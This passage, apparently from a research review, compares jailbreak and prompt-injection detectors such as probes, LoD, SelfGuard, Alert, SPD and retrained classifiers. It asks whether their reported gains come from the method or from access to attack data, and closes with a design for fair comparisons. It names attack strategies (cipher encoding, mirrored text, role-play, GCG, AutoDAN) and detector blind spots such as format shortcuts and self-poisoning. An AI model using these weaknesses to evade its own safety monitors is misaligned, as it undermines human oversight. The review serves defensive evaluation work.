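The medians combine models with very different results. With 5% of clean twins flagged, the final probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B and the standard probe caught 30%. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the final probe caught 58% and the standard probe caught 62%. Training on three applications instead of two changed little. Many of the missed attacks were harmless in practice, because on four of the six models the agent fell for far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones.

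### Tests with other attacks and detectors

All these results come from one benchmark. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the probe from Dong and colleagues to two other models and tested it on attacks and benign prompts that shared a template. The probe's AUROC was 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model, well below the 0.934 to 0.979 in the original paper. The matched benign prompts may explain part of the drop, but the models, the attacks and the prompt format also changed.

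Gupta and Tembey also found that the ranking of two probes depended on which attacks they counted. On the Qwen model, the adapted probe scored higher than PIShield on attacks that succeeded (0.873 to 0.637) but lower on attacks that failed (0.812 to 0.898).

Kale and Vishwanath compared their probes only with the simple text filter, not with released text detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors on AgentDojo's tool outputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best one, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results for the probes, which were trained on AgentDojo attacks and evaluated on a different test.

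A detector called PIGuard caught only 2.1%, although it had the highest score, 95.1%, on BIPIA, one of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks used in Liu's test, but they had the same form.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into tool outputs from a simulated shop. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't. The second figure is uncertain because it covers only nine instructions. Still, there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text changed.

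## Jailbreak detectors presented as needing no attack data

Developers can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Several recent papers therefore propose detectors that don't train on any jailbreaks, and present this as a major advantage. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector trained on particular attacks learns parameters specific to them, which may not carry over to new ones. Akhi's prompt-injection classifier fits this argument, since it missed most obfuscated attacks until it trained on some. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that harmful examples are scarce and sensitive.

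But a detector that needs "no attack data" may still train on plainly worded requests labelled as harmful. It is attack-free if it trains without jailbreaks, and supervision-free only if it uses no labelled harmful examples. MTK, which stored harmful prompts, was attack-free rather than supervision-free. If an attack-free detector beats a supervision-free one, the labelled requests may be the reason.

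### How Learning to Detect works

Learning to Detect (LoD) screens inputs to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It has a supervised stage followed by a benign-only one:

1. At each layer $l$, it trains a linear classifier on the model's activations $e^l$ to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, $C_l(e^l) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_l^{\top}e^l + b_l)$. The training data are 100 pairs of one safe and one unsafe question, each with a computer-generated image to match.
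2. It keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on another 100 pairs, and puts their probabilities for each input in a list $S$.
3. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the lists from 320 safe inputs. If $\hat S$ is the reconstruction of a list, the anomaly score is the squared error, $\delta = \|\hat S - S\|_2^2$.

Suppose LoD keeps three layers. A safe question might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an error of 0.01. A jailbreak might give 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The autoencoder has learned only safe patterns, so it might reconstruct these as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for an error of 0.42.

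The idea is that a jailbreak changes the model's final output but leaves traces of the harmful request in earlier layers. On average, the layer classifiers gave jailbreaks a higher probability of being unsafe than safe inputs, but a lower one than undisguised unsafe questions.

Liang and colleagues tested LoD on three models against five attacks and compared it with five other detectors. They used two sets of safe test inputs, SEED-Bench for the main results and MM-Vet2 for an appendix. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, LLaVA.

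| Detector | Lowest, SEED-Bench | Average, SEED-Bench | Lowest, MM-Vet2 | Average, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9636 | 0.9798 |
| JailGuard | 0.6159 | 0.7292 | 0.3485 | 0.4808 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.4527 | 0.8665 | 0.3253 | 0.8065 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.3723 | 0.5515 | 0.3598 | 0.5457 |
| CIDER | 0.2409 | 0.4508 | 0.1966 | 0.3935 |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.0563 | 0.7303 | 0.0327 | 0.6079 |

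GradSafe-Zero's lowest score, on an attack called UMK, is worse than guessing. It ranked UMK inputs as safer than about 94% of the safe SEED-Bench questions, so it does separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

### Equal access to jailbreaks but not to labels

GradSafe has two versions. GradSafe-Zero uses a small default set of safe and unsafe prompts to decide which gradients to compare. GradSafe-Adapt also trains on labelled examples from the setting where it will be used. Liang and colleagues left GradSafe-Adapt out of the main comparison because it needs jailbreak labels. This is fair, since LoD doesn't train on jailbreaks.

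An appendix reports results for GradSafe-Adapt after training on ToxicChat. On SEED-Bench, it averaged 0.854 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.892 on CogVLM, well below LoD. Its LLaVA scores match GradSafe-Zero's to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. ToxicChat consists of text conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well GradSafe would do after training on jailbreaks that use images.

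The detectors had less equal access to labelled harmful requests. JailGuard compares a model's responses to altered copies of an input and, like CIDER and MirrorCheck, learns no parameters from such requests. HiddenDetect relies on a list of words typical of refusals. LoD trains a classifier at every layer on 100 labelled unsafe questions and uses another 100 to choose layers. Its lead could come from its design or from those labels.

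A plain classifier trained on the same pairs would help separate the effect of the method from that of the training data. LoD already contains such classifiers, so the simplest baseline would be the classifier on the best single layer, chosen on the validation pairs, or the average probability over all the layers. The paper reports neither. Its ablations replace the layer probabilities with raw activations or HiddenDetect's features, or remove the autoencoder.

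The version without the autoencoder is the closest to a plain classifier. It flags an input if the probability at any layer exceeds that layer's threshold, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.710 to 0.879 across models. This is a weak baseline, because one unreliable layer can cause a false alarm. It may also be at a disadvantage if Liang and colleagues computed the AUROC from yes-or-no flags, because a rule that caught every attack and flagged a quarter of safe inputs would then score only 0.875.

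In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) defend the autoencoder by showing that safe and attacked inputs overlap at each layer. They measure the overlap from the highest safe value to the lowest attacked one, so a single unusual input can make it large even if the layer ranks nearly all inputs correctly.

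The revision also tests training the second-stage autoencoder on both safe and unsafe questions. The average AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA (0.982 to 0.985), barely changed on CogVLM and fell on Qwen2.5-VL (0.984 to 0.973). Both versions use labels in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show how LoD would compare with a plain classifier.

The results support the claim that LoD can detect several attacks without training on them. Liang and colleagues would need the matched-data baseline to show that the autoencoder causes LoD's lead.

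### Changing the safe test inputs

The safe test questions and the attacks come from different datasets. Four of the five attacks use altered versions of unsafe questions from MM-SafetyBench, and the fifth, HADES, has its own dataset. LoD wasn't trained on these datasets or on SEED-Bench, so it couldn't have learned to recognise them, as Fomin's probes might have. Its score could still reflect differences between the datasets that are unrelated to harm.

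Using MM-Vet2 instead of SEED-Bench for the safe inputs lowered LoD's average AUROC on LLaVA by only 0.02, and LoD stayed well ahead. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LoD's average detection rate across the same five attacks fell much more, from 99.9% with SEED-Bench to about 49% with MM-Vet2 in the revised paper. HiddenDetect caught 32% with MM-Vet2.

The clearest case is MML, an attack that hides the harmful request in mirrored text inside the image. On LLaVA, LoD's detection rate for MML fell from 100% to zero, even though the AUROC was still 0.96. Reconstruction errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 for MML attacks and never exceeded 0.24 for SEED-Bench questions, but they were as high as 0.75 for some MM-Vet2 questions. A threshold that flagged only 1% of MM-Vet2 questions was therefore too high to catch any MML attacks.

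Liang and colleagues also found that LoD's scores on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics were mostly similar to its scores on MM-Vet2. They didn't put harmless requests into the attack formats, a test that would show whether LoD responds to the harmful content or to the format.

### SelfGuard and its list of harmful concepts

SelfGuard comes closer to being supervision-free. It trains on 239 benign image-text pairs and alters them to create stand-ins for attacks. Some alterations mismatch the image and text, for example by swapping in the text from another pair. Others insert a description of a harmful concept or add a role-play instruction. SelfGuard learns a separate score for each of these three types of alteration and combines the scores.

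The harmful concepts come from a list of 13 categories, and GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. Jing and colleagues therefore needed no labelled harmful examples for training, but they did specify which subjects are harmful. The closest rival, JailDAM, also trains on benign data and uses a list of harmful concepts. The table gives AUROCs on three benchmarks.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
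|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SelfGuard without the harmful-concept score | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.920 |

SelfGuard outperforms JailDAM when both use a list of harmful concepts, but falls behind when it works without one. Removing the list also removes one of SelfGuard's three scores, so the missing data doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, comparing SelfGuard with the list to a detector without one could easily overstate the benefit of SelfGuard's training method.

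Jing and colleagues also used attack data to set the detection threshold, which they chose using 60 benign examples and 60 real harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench. The threshold affects results such as false-positive rates, but not the AUROCs.

They also trained and tested SelfGuard on both MM-Vet and SEED-Bench to see whether it relies on a particular source of benign data. The attacks always came from JailBreakV-28K.

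| Benign training data | AUROC, tested with MM-Vet | AUROC, tested with SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.940 | 0.947 |

Changing the benign source between training and testing lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01, so SelfGuard doesn't seem to treat only familiar datasets as safe. But in all four tests the attacks came from a different source than the benign inputs, so a detector could do well by recognising something about the format of JailBreakV-28K.

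Jing and colleagues address this in a second experiment on FigStep, an attack that puts harmful requests into images as text. They turned harmless prompts into similar images and varied the fonts and colours in the same way for the harmful and harmless images. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.826 with benign inputs from MM-Vet to 0.545 with the new images, and one version of HiddenDetect fell from 0.810 to 0.170. SelfGuard still scored 0.998.

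This is strong evidence that the two rival detectors had relied partly on the format. SelfGuard's score is harder to interpret, because the paper describes matching the images but not the accompanying text. Every harmless image came with the instruction "Answer the question in the image." If the harmful images came with a different instruction, a detector could tell the classes apart by the wording alone.

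### Alert and a baseline with the same prompts

*Alert*, whose "zero-shot" setting allows labelled harmful prompts in training but no jailbreak templates, is attack-free but not supervision-free.

Alert uses activations from the model's fourth layer. Inside each layer, the model multiplies two sets of numbers, one of which gates the other. The positions that respond most to harmful content tend to differ between the two sets, so multiplying them can weaken the signal. Alert therefore reads both sets before the multiplication. It averages each set over the prompt's tokens, giving less weight to tokens unlike those in ordinary prompts, and trains a small network on each average.

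Alert's developers controlled for data more carefully than Liang and colleagues did. They refitted three rivals, JBShield, Gradient Cuff and FJD, on the same benign and harmful prompts, although they list no such adjustment for GradSafe. Alert's accuracy on Llama 3, averaged over three benchmarks and three attacks, was 96.3%, compared with 75.8% for the best rival.

However, accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that separates benign prompts from plainly worded harmful ones may be wrong for jailbreaks. The refitted JBShield flagged almost nothing on Llama 3 and was about 50% accurate. It may still have ranked jailbreaks above benign prompts, but the paper doesn't report AUROCs, which would show whether it did.

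An ablation provides the matched-data baseline that LoD lacks. It trains the same type of network on the same prompts but uses the fourth layer's ordinary activations. On Llama 3 and AdvBench, this baseline caught no jailbreaks from the AutoDAN attack and was 49.0% accurate. Using the two sets of numbers from before the multiplication instead raised accuracy to 93.8%. Weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%, and access to data can't explain either gain.

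The baseline may still be weaker than necessary, because the ablation tried ordinary activations from only the first and fourth layers. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe did well on Llama-2 after similar training, so a plain classifier on a better layer might have come much closer to Alert's performance.

Jailbreaks also influenced Alert's design. Its developers chose the fourth layer after comparing benign, harmful and AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3, and AutoDAN was one of the test attacks. They also used jailbreaks to choose which features to read. The effect is probably limited, because the same design averaged 90.0% accuracy on Vicuna and 94.4% on Mistral.

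The benign test prompts closely match the harmful ones in wording because GPT-5 rewrote each harmful prompt as a harmless one with a similar structure, for example by changing a request to build a bomb into one to build a chair. But only the harmful prompts were put into jailbreak templates. On XSTest with Llama 3, the reported scores imply that Alert caught all 40 jailbreaks from each attack and flagged 3 of 39 benign prompts. Alert may have detected the harmful requests, or it may flag any request in an unusual template. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show which explanation is right.

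### How much a few attack examples can do

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, chose to train their detector, SPD, on successful jailbreaks. SPD uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in a model's reply. Jailbreaks tend to make the first tokens of the reply less certain, and SPD trains a support vector machine to recognise such changes.

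For the Vicuna model, SPD's training data included 585 jailbreaks from three attacks but only 5 from a fourth, PAP, which rewords harmful requests as persuasive appeals. SPD caught 84% of new PAP prompts, slightly more than the 79% it caught from PAIR, an attack with 185 training examples. Training on other attacks may therefore have helped SPD detect PAP, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 25 PAP prompts and the five PAP training examples may also have helped.

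SPD also worked with very little attack data. For GPT-4, Candogan and colleagues trained it on nine jailbreaks from the GCG attack and six from AutoDAN. It caught 9 of 15 new GCG prompts and all 25 new AutoDAN prompts, while flagging 9% to 10% of benign prompts.

The comparison with other detectors favors SPD, because it trained on the tested attacks and the others did not. Its benign training and test prompts also came from the same two datasets. But the results weaken the argument that detectors must avoid attack data because nobody can collect future attacks. A developer can train on existing attacks and hope that some of what the detector learns carries over to new ones. To show that attack-free training works better on new attacks, researchers would have to train a plain classifier on existing jailbreaks and compare it with the attack-free detector on a held-out attack family. The papers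 on LoD, SelfGuard and Alert don't include that comparison.

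## Detectors retrained as new attacks appear

A developer can collect new attacks as they appear and retrain the detector on them. Fresh attack data is then part of the defence, so giving it to only one detector in a comparison isn't necessarily unfair. The source of the improvement still matters, because collecting prompts, labelling them and designing a better training method require very different resources.

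### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They can use it to train a detector on early prompts and test it on later ones. The benign prompts come from WildChat and keep their original dates.

Piet and colleagues had to simulate the dates of about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, which come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the time, they drew in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. Otherwise they drew in proportion to how fast a jailbreak was gaining votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The other 900 jailbreaks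 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, with real dates and labels that the researchers checked by hand. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

The 3,000 simulated attacks reuse only 74 jailbreak texts. Once a text has appeared, later copies differ only in the harmful request, which probably makes them easier for a retrained detector to catch than real attacks that people keep rewriting. The jailbreaks and benign prompts also come from different sources, so a detector could partly rely on the kind of shortcut Fomin found in pooled prompt datasets.

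### True labels and the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of data with human labels. When the model was not retrained, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained it every week on its own labels. If $D_t$ is the training set in week $t$, $f_t$ is the detector trained on it, and $X_t$ is the set of prompts that arrive that week, the next training set is

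$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(x, f_t(x)) : x \in X_t\}.$$

The detector labels each new prompt $x$ as an attack or benign, and the next detector trains on that label, $f_t(x)$, as if it were correct. For comparison, the researchers also retrained a detector on every prompt's true label. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

| Detector | Missed at a 1% false-positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
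|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly, true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The two retrained detectors used the same model and prompts and differed only in their labels. The true labels made no measurable difference, so the improvement came from the new prompts. The improvement is clearer at the stricter threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the gap between the first-month detector and the others was 1.8 points, which is smaller than the confidence interval of ±2 points on the first-month detector's detection rate over ten runs.

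Retraining also gave the detector far more data, so the amount of data could matter as well as its dates. But the first-month detector did well at first and then declined, which suggests it needed newer examples. Without retraining, starting with a month of labelled data instead of a week also made no difference at a 1% false-positive rate, though it helped a little at 0.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of new jailbreaks from that of new benign prompts, since each week added both.

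Piet and colleagues also tested Meta's Prompt Guard, which missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for their retrained detector. They present this gap as evidence for their retraining method, but Prompt Guard is a much smaller model and they didn't train it on their dataset. The first-month detector missed only 2.0%, so retraining accounts for 1.8 points of the 12.9-point gap.

### What the detector's own labels depend on

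Retraining on the detector's own labels worked much less well when Piet and colleagues started with less labelled data, retrained less often or used a weaker model. The table gives detection rates, in percent, at a 1% false-positive rate. The "frozen" model is Llama-3.2-3B with only a new final layer trained, and TinyLlama is about a third of its size.

| Model and labelled data at the start | Retraining | No retraining | True labels | Own labels |
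|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one month | Weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama, one week | Weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama, one week | Monthly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 96.7 |
| Llama, one week | Every two months | 98.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Frozen Llama, one month | Weekly | 96.4 | 99.9 | 95.6 |
| TinyLlama, one month | Weekly | 93.5 | 99.7 | 94.6 |

Every version caught at least 99.7% of jailbreaks when retrained on true labels, but only the first did when retrained on its own labels. With their own labels, four of the six did slightly worse than the same model without retraining. The researchers ran most of these experiments once, so the smallest differences may be noise, but true labels are ahead by more than 2 percentage points in every row except the first.

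The choice of model therefore matters a lot when the detector labels its own data, because a better model produces better labels for its successor to train on. It hardly matters when someone supplies true labels. The frozen and fully trained models differ by 4.2 points when they use their own labels, and by 0.1 points in the opposite direction when they use true ones.

Malware researchers had already encountered this problem. When a detector misses a new attack, it labels the attack as benign, and the next version is trained on that wrong label. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this "self-poisoning". *MORPH* (2024) explains why frequent updates can help when attacks change gradually. Each version can recognise many of the slightly altered attacks and learn from them before the next change. This fits the results for jailbreaks, where the detector's own labels were less useful when it was retrained less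 often.

Retraining only on the most informative prompts didn't help either. When Piet and colleagues retrained the one-month detector on just the half of the data it was least certain about, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least certain about, even though they may be the most useful to learn from.

### A monitor that tests whether a jailbreak works

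A completely new kind of attack could defeat retraining on the detector's own labels. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which checks what a prompt does to a language model:

1. It looks only at prompts that led to a harmful response, according to OpenAI's moderation tool.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
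3. The monitor combines that possible jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to another language model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, it flags the original prompt.

This catches jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. It involves no training, and the researchers call it unsupervised, but they used well-known jailbreaks to choose the ten requests and gave three example jailbreaks to the language model in the second step. The monitor therefore had some access to attack data by the definition used here.

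At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. Many of the attempts did no harm because the jailbreak was weak or the request was mild, so missing them may not matter much. Among jailbreaks that produced a harmful response, the monitor missed 4.1%. The monitor has to wait for the model's response, while the detector can block a prompt before the model answers.

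The monitor caught 59% of GCG prompts and 40% of AutoDAN prompts, while the retrained detector caught 12% and 9%. Both attacks use automated search, and neither appears in the dataset. If such attacks suddenly appeared in real traffic, the detector would label about nine in ten of them as benign and train on those labels. Piet and colleagues didn't test whether it could recover.

On the original dataset, 57% of the jailbreaks that the detector missed had produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught three quarters of those. But the detector missed only 0.2% of the 3,900 jailbreaks, or seven or eight, so these percentages probably describe a handful of prompts. The GCG and AutoDAN results are much stronger evidence that the two systems complement each other.

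### How many examples of an attack are enough

Defenders also need to know how many examples of a new attack to collect. In image anomaly detection, a few dozen outliers were sometimes enough. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied the question for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*, using a benchmark that varies how many attacks a defence is shown.

They used six jailbreak strategies, gave the defences between 1 and 25 successful examples of each, and tested the defences on new attacks. Some test attacks used the same version of the strategy and others used an unseen variant. For example, one strategy hides a request in a Caesar cipher or in number codes, and its unseen variant uses Morse code.

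Every defence could also use variants of the observed attacks. A language model generated these by applying each attack's strategy to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The best defence fine-tuned an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the observed attacks, thousands of generated variants and benign prompts. After one observed example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on the versions the classifier had seen and more than 15 on unseen variants.

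Peng and colleagues gave the same attack data to four other defences, so access to attacks doesn't explain the differences in their results. One of the four uses a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks. It also worked well on familiar versions after one example, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on unseen variants.

The ranking of the defences depended on the number of generated attack variants. Without any variants, adding a safety reminder to each prompt worked better than the fine-tuned classifier. With the full set, the classifier's average attack success rate fell from 12% to about 1.3%, while the reminder barely improved. The researchers repeated examples when there were fewer variants to keep the training set the same size, so the classifier benefited from more varied attacks and not just from more training.

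The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the defences refused different shares of benign prompts. Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep the system's original refusal rate, but they both trained it and measured refusals on WildChat prompts. They note that Llama Guard 2 probably hadn't been trained on WildChat. Part of the gain may come from learning what those benign prompts look like, which could allow a stricter threshold for attacks without refusing more of them.

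### Retraining in deployed systems

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adopted this approach for the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4, aiming to reinforce them within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. A companion report describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless advanced biology questions wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

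This split is closer to real use than a random one because the test attacks came later than the training attacks. But both sets came from the same red-teaming programme, so some attackers may have reused their strategies.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared their detector of the same name with Llama Guard. AdaptiveGuard treats prompts unlike its normal training data as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. The researchers updated Llama Guard on the same prompts with the same procedure. Over ten attacks, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, and Llama Guard needed four.

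The detectors received matching updates but had different earlier training. AdaptiveGuard had already learned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text using 17,176 jailbreak prompts, which may be why it adapted faster. Yang and colleagues also used only prompts that AdaptiveGuard had already recognised as unusual, which could favour it further.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which runs in a commercial product from the security company Sangfor. The researchers retrained its detector in six rounds, each for a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harmful content. In each round, language models turned at least 30 real examples into about 4,000 harmful and benign training prompts.

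The system trains on every prompt in the batch that the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about, and on only some of the easier ones. In two rounds, Ming and colleagues compared this selection with plain training on the full batch. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| New threat | Before the round | Full batch | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
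| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the new batch. The selection method added 1.3 points in one round and nothing in the other, but it reduced training compute by using only 56% to 69% of the prompts. Generating a good batch from 30 examples is also part of the method, and this experiment doesn't compare ways of doing that.

Ming and colleagues report much larger leads over detectors that didn't train on the new threats. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, for example, their detector scored 99.0 and the best ready-made one scored 27.1. AdaptiveGuard is a fairer comparison on four of the threats, because the researchers gave it the full batch for each, and it trailed by 3 to 12 points. On the other two threats, AdaptiveGuard didn't update because it didn't detect the prompts as unusual. When a system triggers its own retraining,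 its method partly determines what data it trains on.

Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to protect the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a detector retrains on submitted attacks, attackers can corrupt it by tampering with the submissions.

### Probes with one to ten positive examples

A probe may need even fewer attack examples, since it has far less to learn than a whole language model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on two tasks other than attack detection. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise answers that contradicted what the model had said without pressure to lie.

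They trained each probe on positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and either an equal number of negative examples or many more. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five highest-scoring probes by 0.045 on spam (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 on honesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, they made almost no difference. Two probes trained on the same few attack examples could therefore differ substantially just because one had more benign data.

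Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the average AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. But performance fell when they multiplied the positives by 10 or 20, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier kept improving with many more variants, so the useful amount of synthetic data seems to depend on the detector and on how varied the generated examples are.

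These tasks may be much easier than detecting attacks. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma could classify correctly when asked, and honesty questions that Llama had answered correctly without pressure. They did this to test whether a probe could find information the model had, but an attacker may succeed because the model doesn't recognise the prompt as harmful. The spammers also weren't trying to evade a probe, while people who write jailbreaks can change them until a detector fails.

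The spam probes' training and test emails came from the same collection, which resembles training and testing on the same attack family. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested those probes on spam text messages instead, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 for probes trained on 1 to 10 positives and lowered the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by about 3 points.

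## How to design a comparison that separates method from data

Researchers can separate the effect of a method from the effect of its data by giving every detector the same data, then changing that data for all of them at once. The steps below are in the order a research team would take them, and most guard against a mistake in one of the earlier cases.

1. List every method's data access. The list should cover the data behind settings, layers, reference sets and thresholds as well as the training data, because attack examples often enter there, as they did when researchers tuned ODIN on the outliers they tested it on. It should also cover benign data, since Kale and Vishwanath cut their probe's false alarms mainly by adding benign examples that matched the attacks. Li and colleagues include a table showing, for each AUROC, which data the probe trained on and which data it scored.
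2. Run each method at every level of access it can use. Otherwise readers can't split a reported gain between method and data.
3. Include a simple classifier trained on the same data. It shows how much anyone could get from the data without the new method. The team has to train it as carefully as its own detector, unlike the weak baseline that once made GT+ look far better than a plain classifier.
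4. Withhold whole attack families and whole sources. With a random split, a detector can recognise a template or a dataset it has already seen, as the prompt-attack classifiers could. Fomin warns that even leaving out a dataset is too easy a test if its makers built it in the same way as the others.
5. Choose settings, layers and thresholds without the test attacks. One well-chosen setting can raise a score a lot, as it did for ODIN on a few pairs of datasets. The researchers behind *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, finished choosing their models on validation data before they used two outside benchmarks, and they trained on neither.
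6. Vary the number of attack examples and plot the results. A ranking may hold at one number and not at another. In image anomaly detection, HSC beat the plain classifier with a handful of outliers and lost to it with more.
7. Repeat the comparison with several draws of the data. MTK caught anything from none to all of the SAA attacks on Mistral, depending on which references it drew.
8. Report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate for each family. An average or an AUROC can hide a family that the detector nearly always misses. With a 5% false-alarm budget, Tehabsim and colleagues found a large family with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% for 11 of their 16 combinations of internal detector and language model.

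These steps measure performance on existing attacks, and attackers who adapt to the detector need a separate test.

### An invented study with three possible outcomes

Suppose a team has built a new jailbreak detector. It compares the detector with an older one and with a logistic regression on a language model's activations. The team has eight families of jailbreak, each from a different source, with 100 test prompts per family. Every detector trains on the same benign prompts, and the team tries three levels of access to attack data:

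- "Benign only" adds no attack data.
- "Plain requests" adds 700 plainly worded harmful requests.
- "Other jailbreaks" adds 350 of those requests and 350 jailbreaks, 50 from each of the seven families not in the test.

The last two levels both have a total of 700, so they differ in the kind of attack data, not the amount. With other jailbreaks, the team trains each detector eight times, each time leaving out a different family and then testing the detector on it.

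Each trained detector gets its own threshold, set to flag 1% of a separate collection of benign prompts from real users. This collection has to be large. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set to flag 5% of 200 prompts could actually flag about 9% by chance. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the true rate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The team therefore uses several thousand prompts and checks the false-positive rate on other benign prompts.

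In their first draft, the developers report that the new detector catches 70% of attacks and the older one 40%. But the new detector was trained on other jailbreaks, and the older one only on benign prompts. The table shows average detection rates, in percent, for three possible outcomes of the rest of the study, with the 70 and the 40 unchanged in each.

| Outcome | Detector | Benign only | Plain requests | Other jailbreaks |
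|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data effect | Older | 40 | 54 | 69 |
| | New | 41 | 55 | 70 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 53 | 68 |
| Method effect | Older | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| | New | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 39 | 44 |
| Interaction | Older | 40 | 52 | 76 |
| | New | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 50 | 77 |

In the data-effect outcome, the detectors score within two points of each other at every level, while the new detector gains 29 points when it is trained on other jailbreaks rather than on benign data alone. The 30-point lead in the draft therefore comes almost entirely from the jailbreak examples. A developer who can get such examples could use logistic regression and do about as well.

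In the method-effect outcome, the new detector leads by at least 26 points at every level. With no attack data, it catches 66% of attacks, while its rivals catch 43% and 44% with jailbreaks, so unequal access can't explain its lead. Similarly, Raghuram and colleagues found that JTLA, which trains only on clean images, usually beat detectors trained on the test attack.

In the interaction outcome, the new detector leads the older one by 22 points with benign data only and by 14 with plain requests, but trails it by 6 with other jailbreaks. The interaction, calculated as in the first section, is 70 − 62 − 76 + 40 = −28 points. The ranking depends on access to jailbreak examples, since the new detector is the best of the three choices without them and the worst with them.

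Giving every detector the same 350 jailbreaks can put a method built for scarce data at a disadvantage. The new detector in the interaction outcome, for example, may be designed to get the most out of benign prompts, so its developer could fairly object to a study that tested only at that generous level of access. Testing at several levels addresses the objection because the method can then show its strength where data are scarce, as methods that ignore labels did in the simulated industrial data from Wheat and colleagues.

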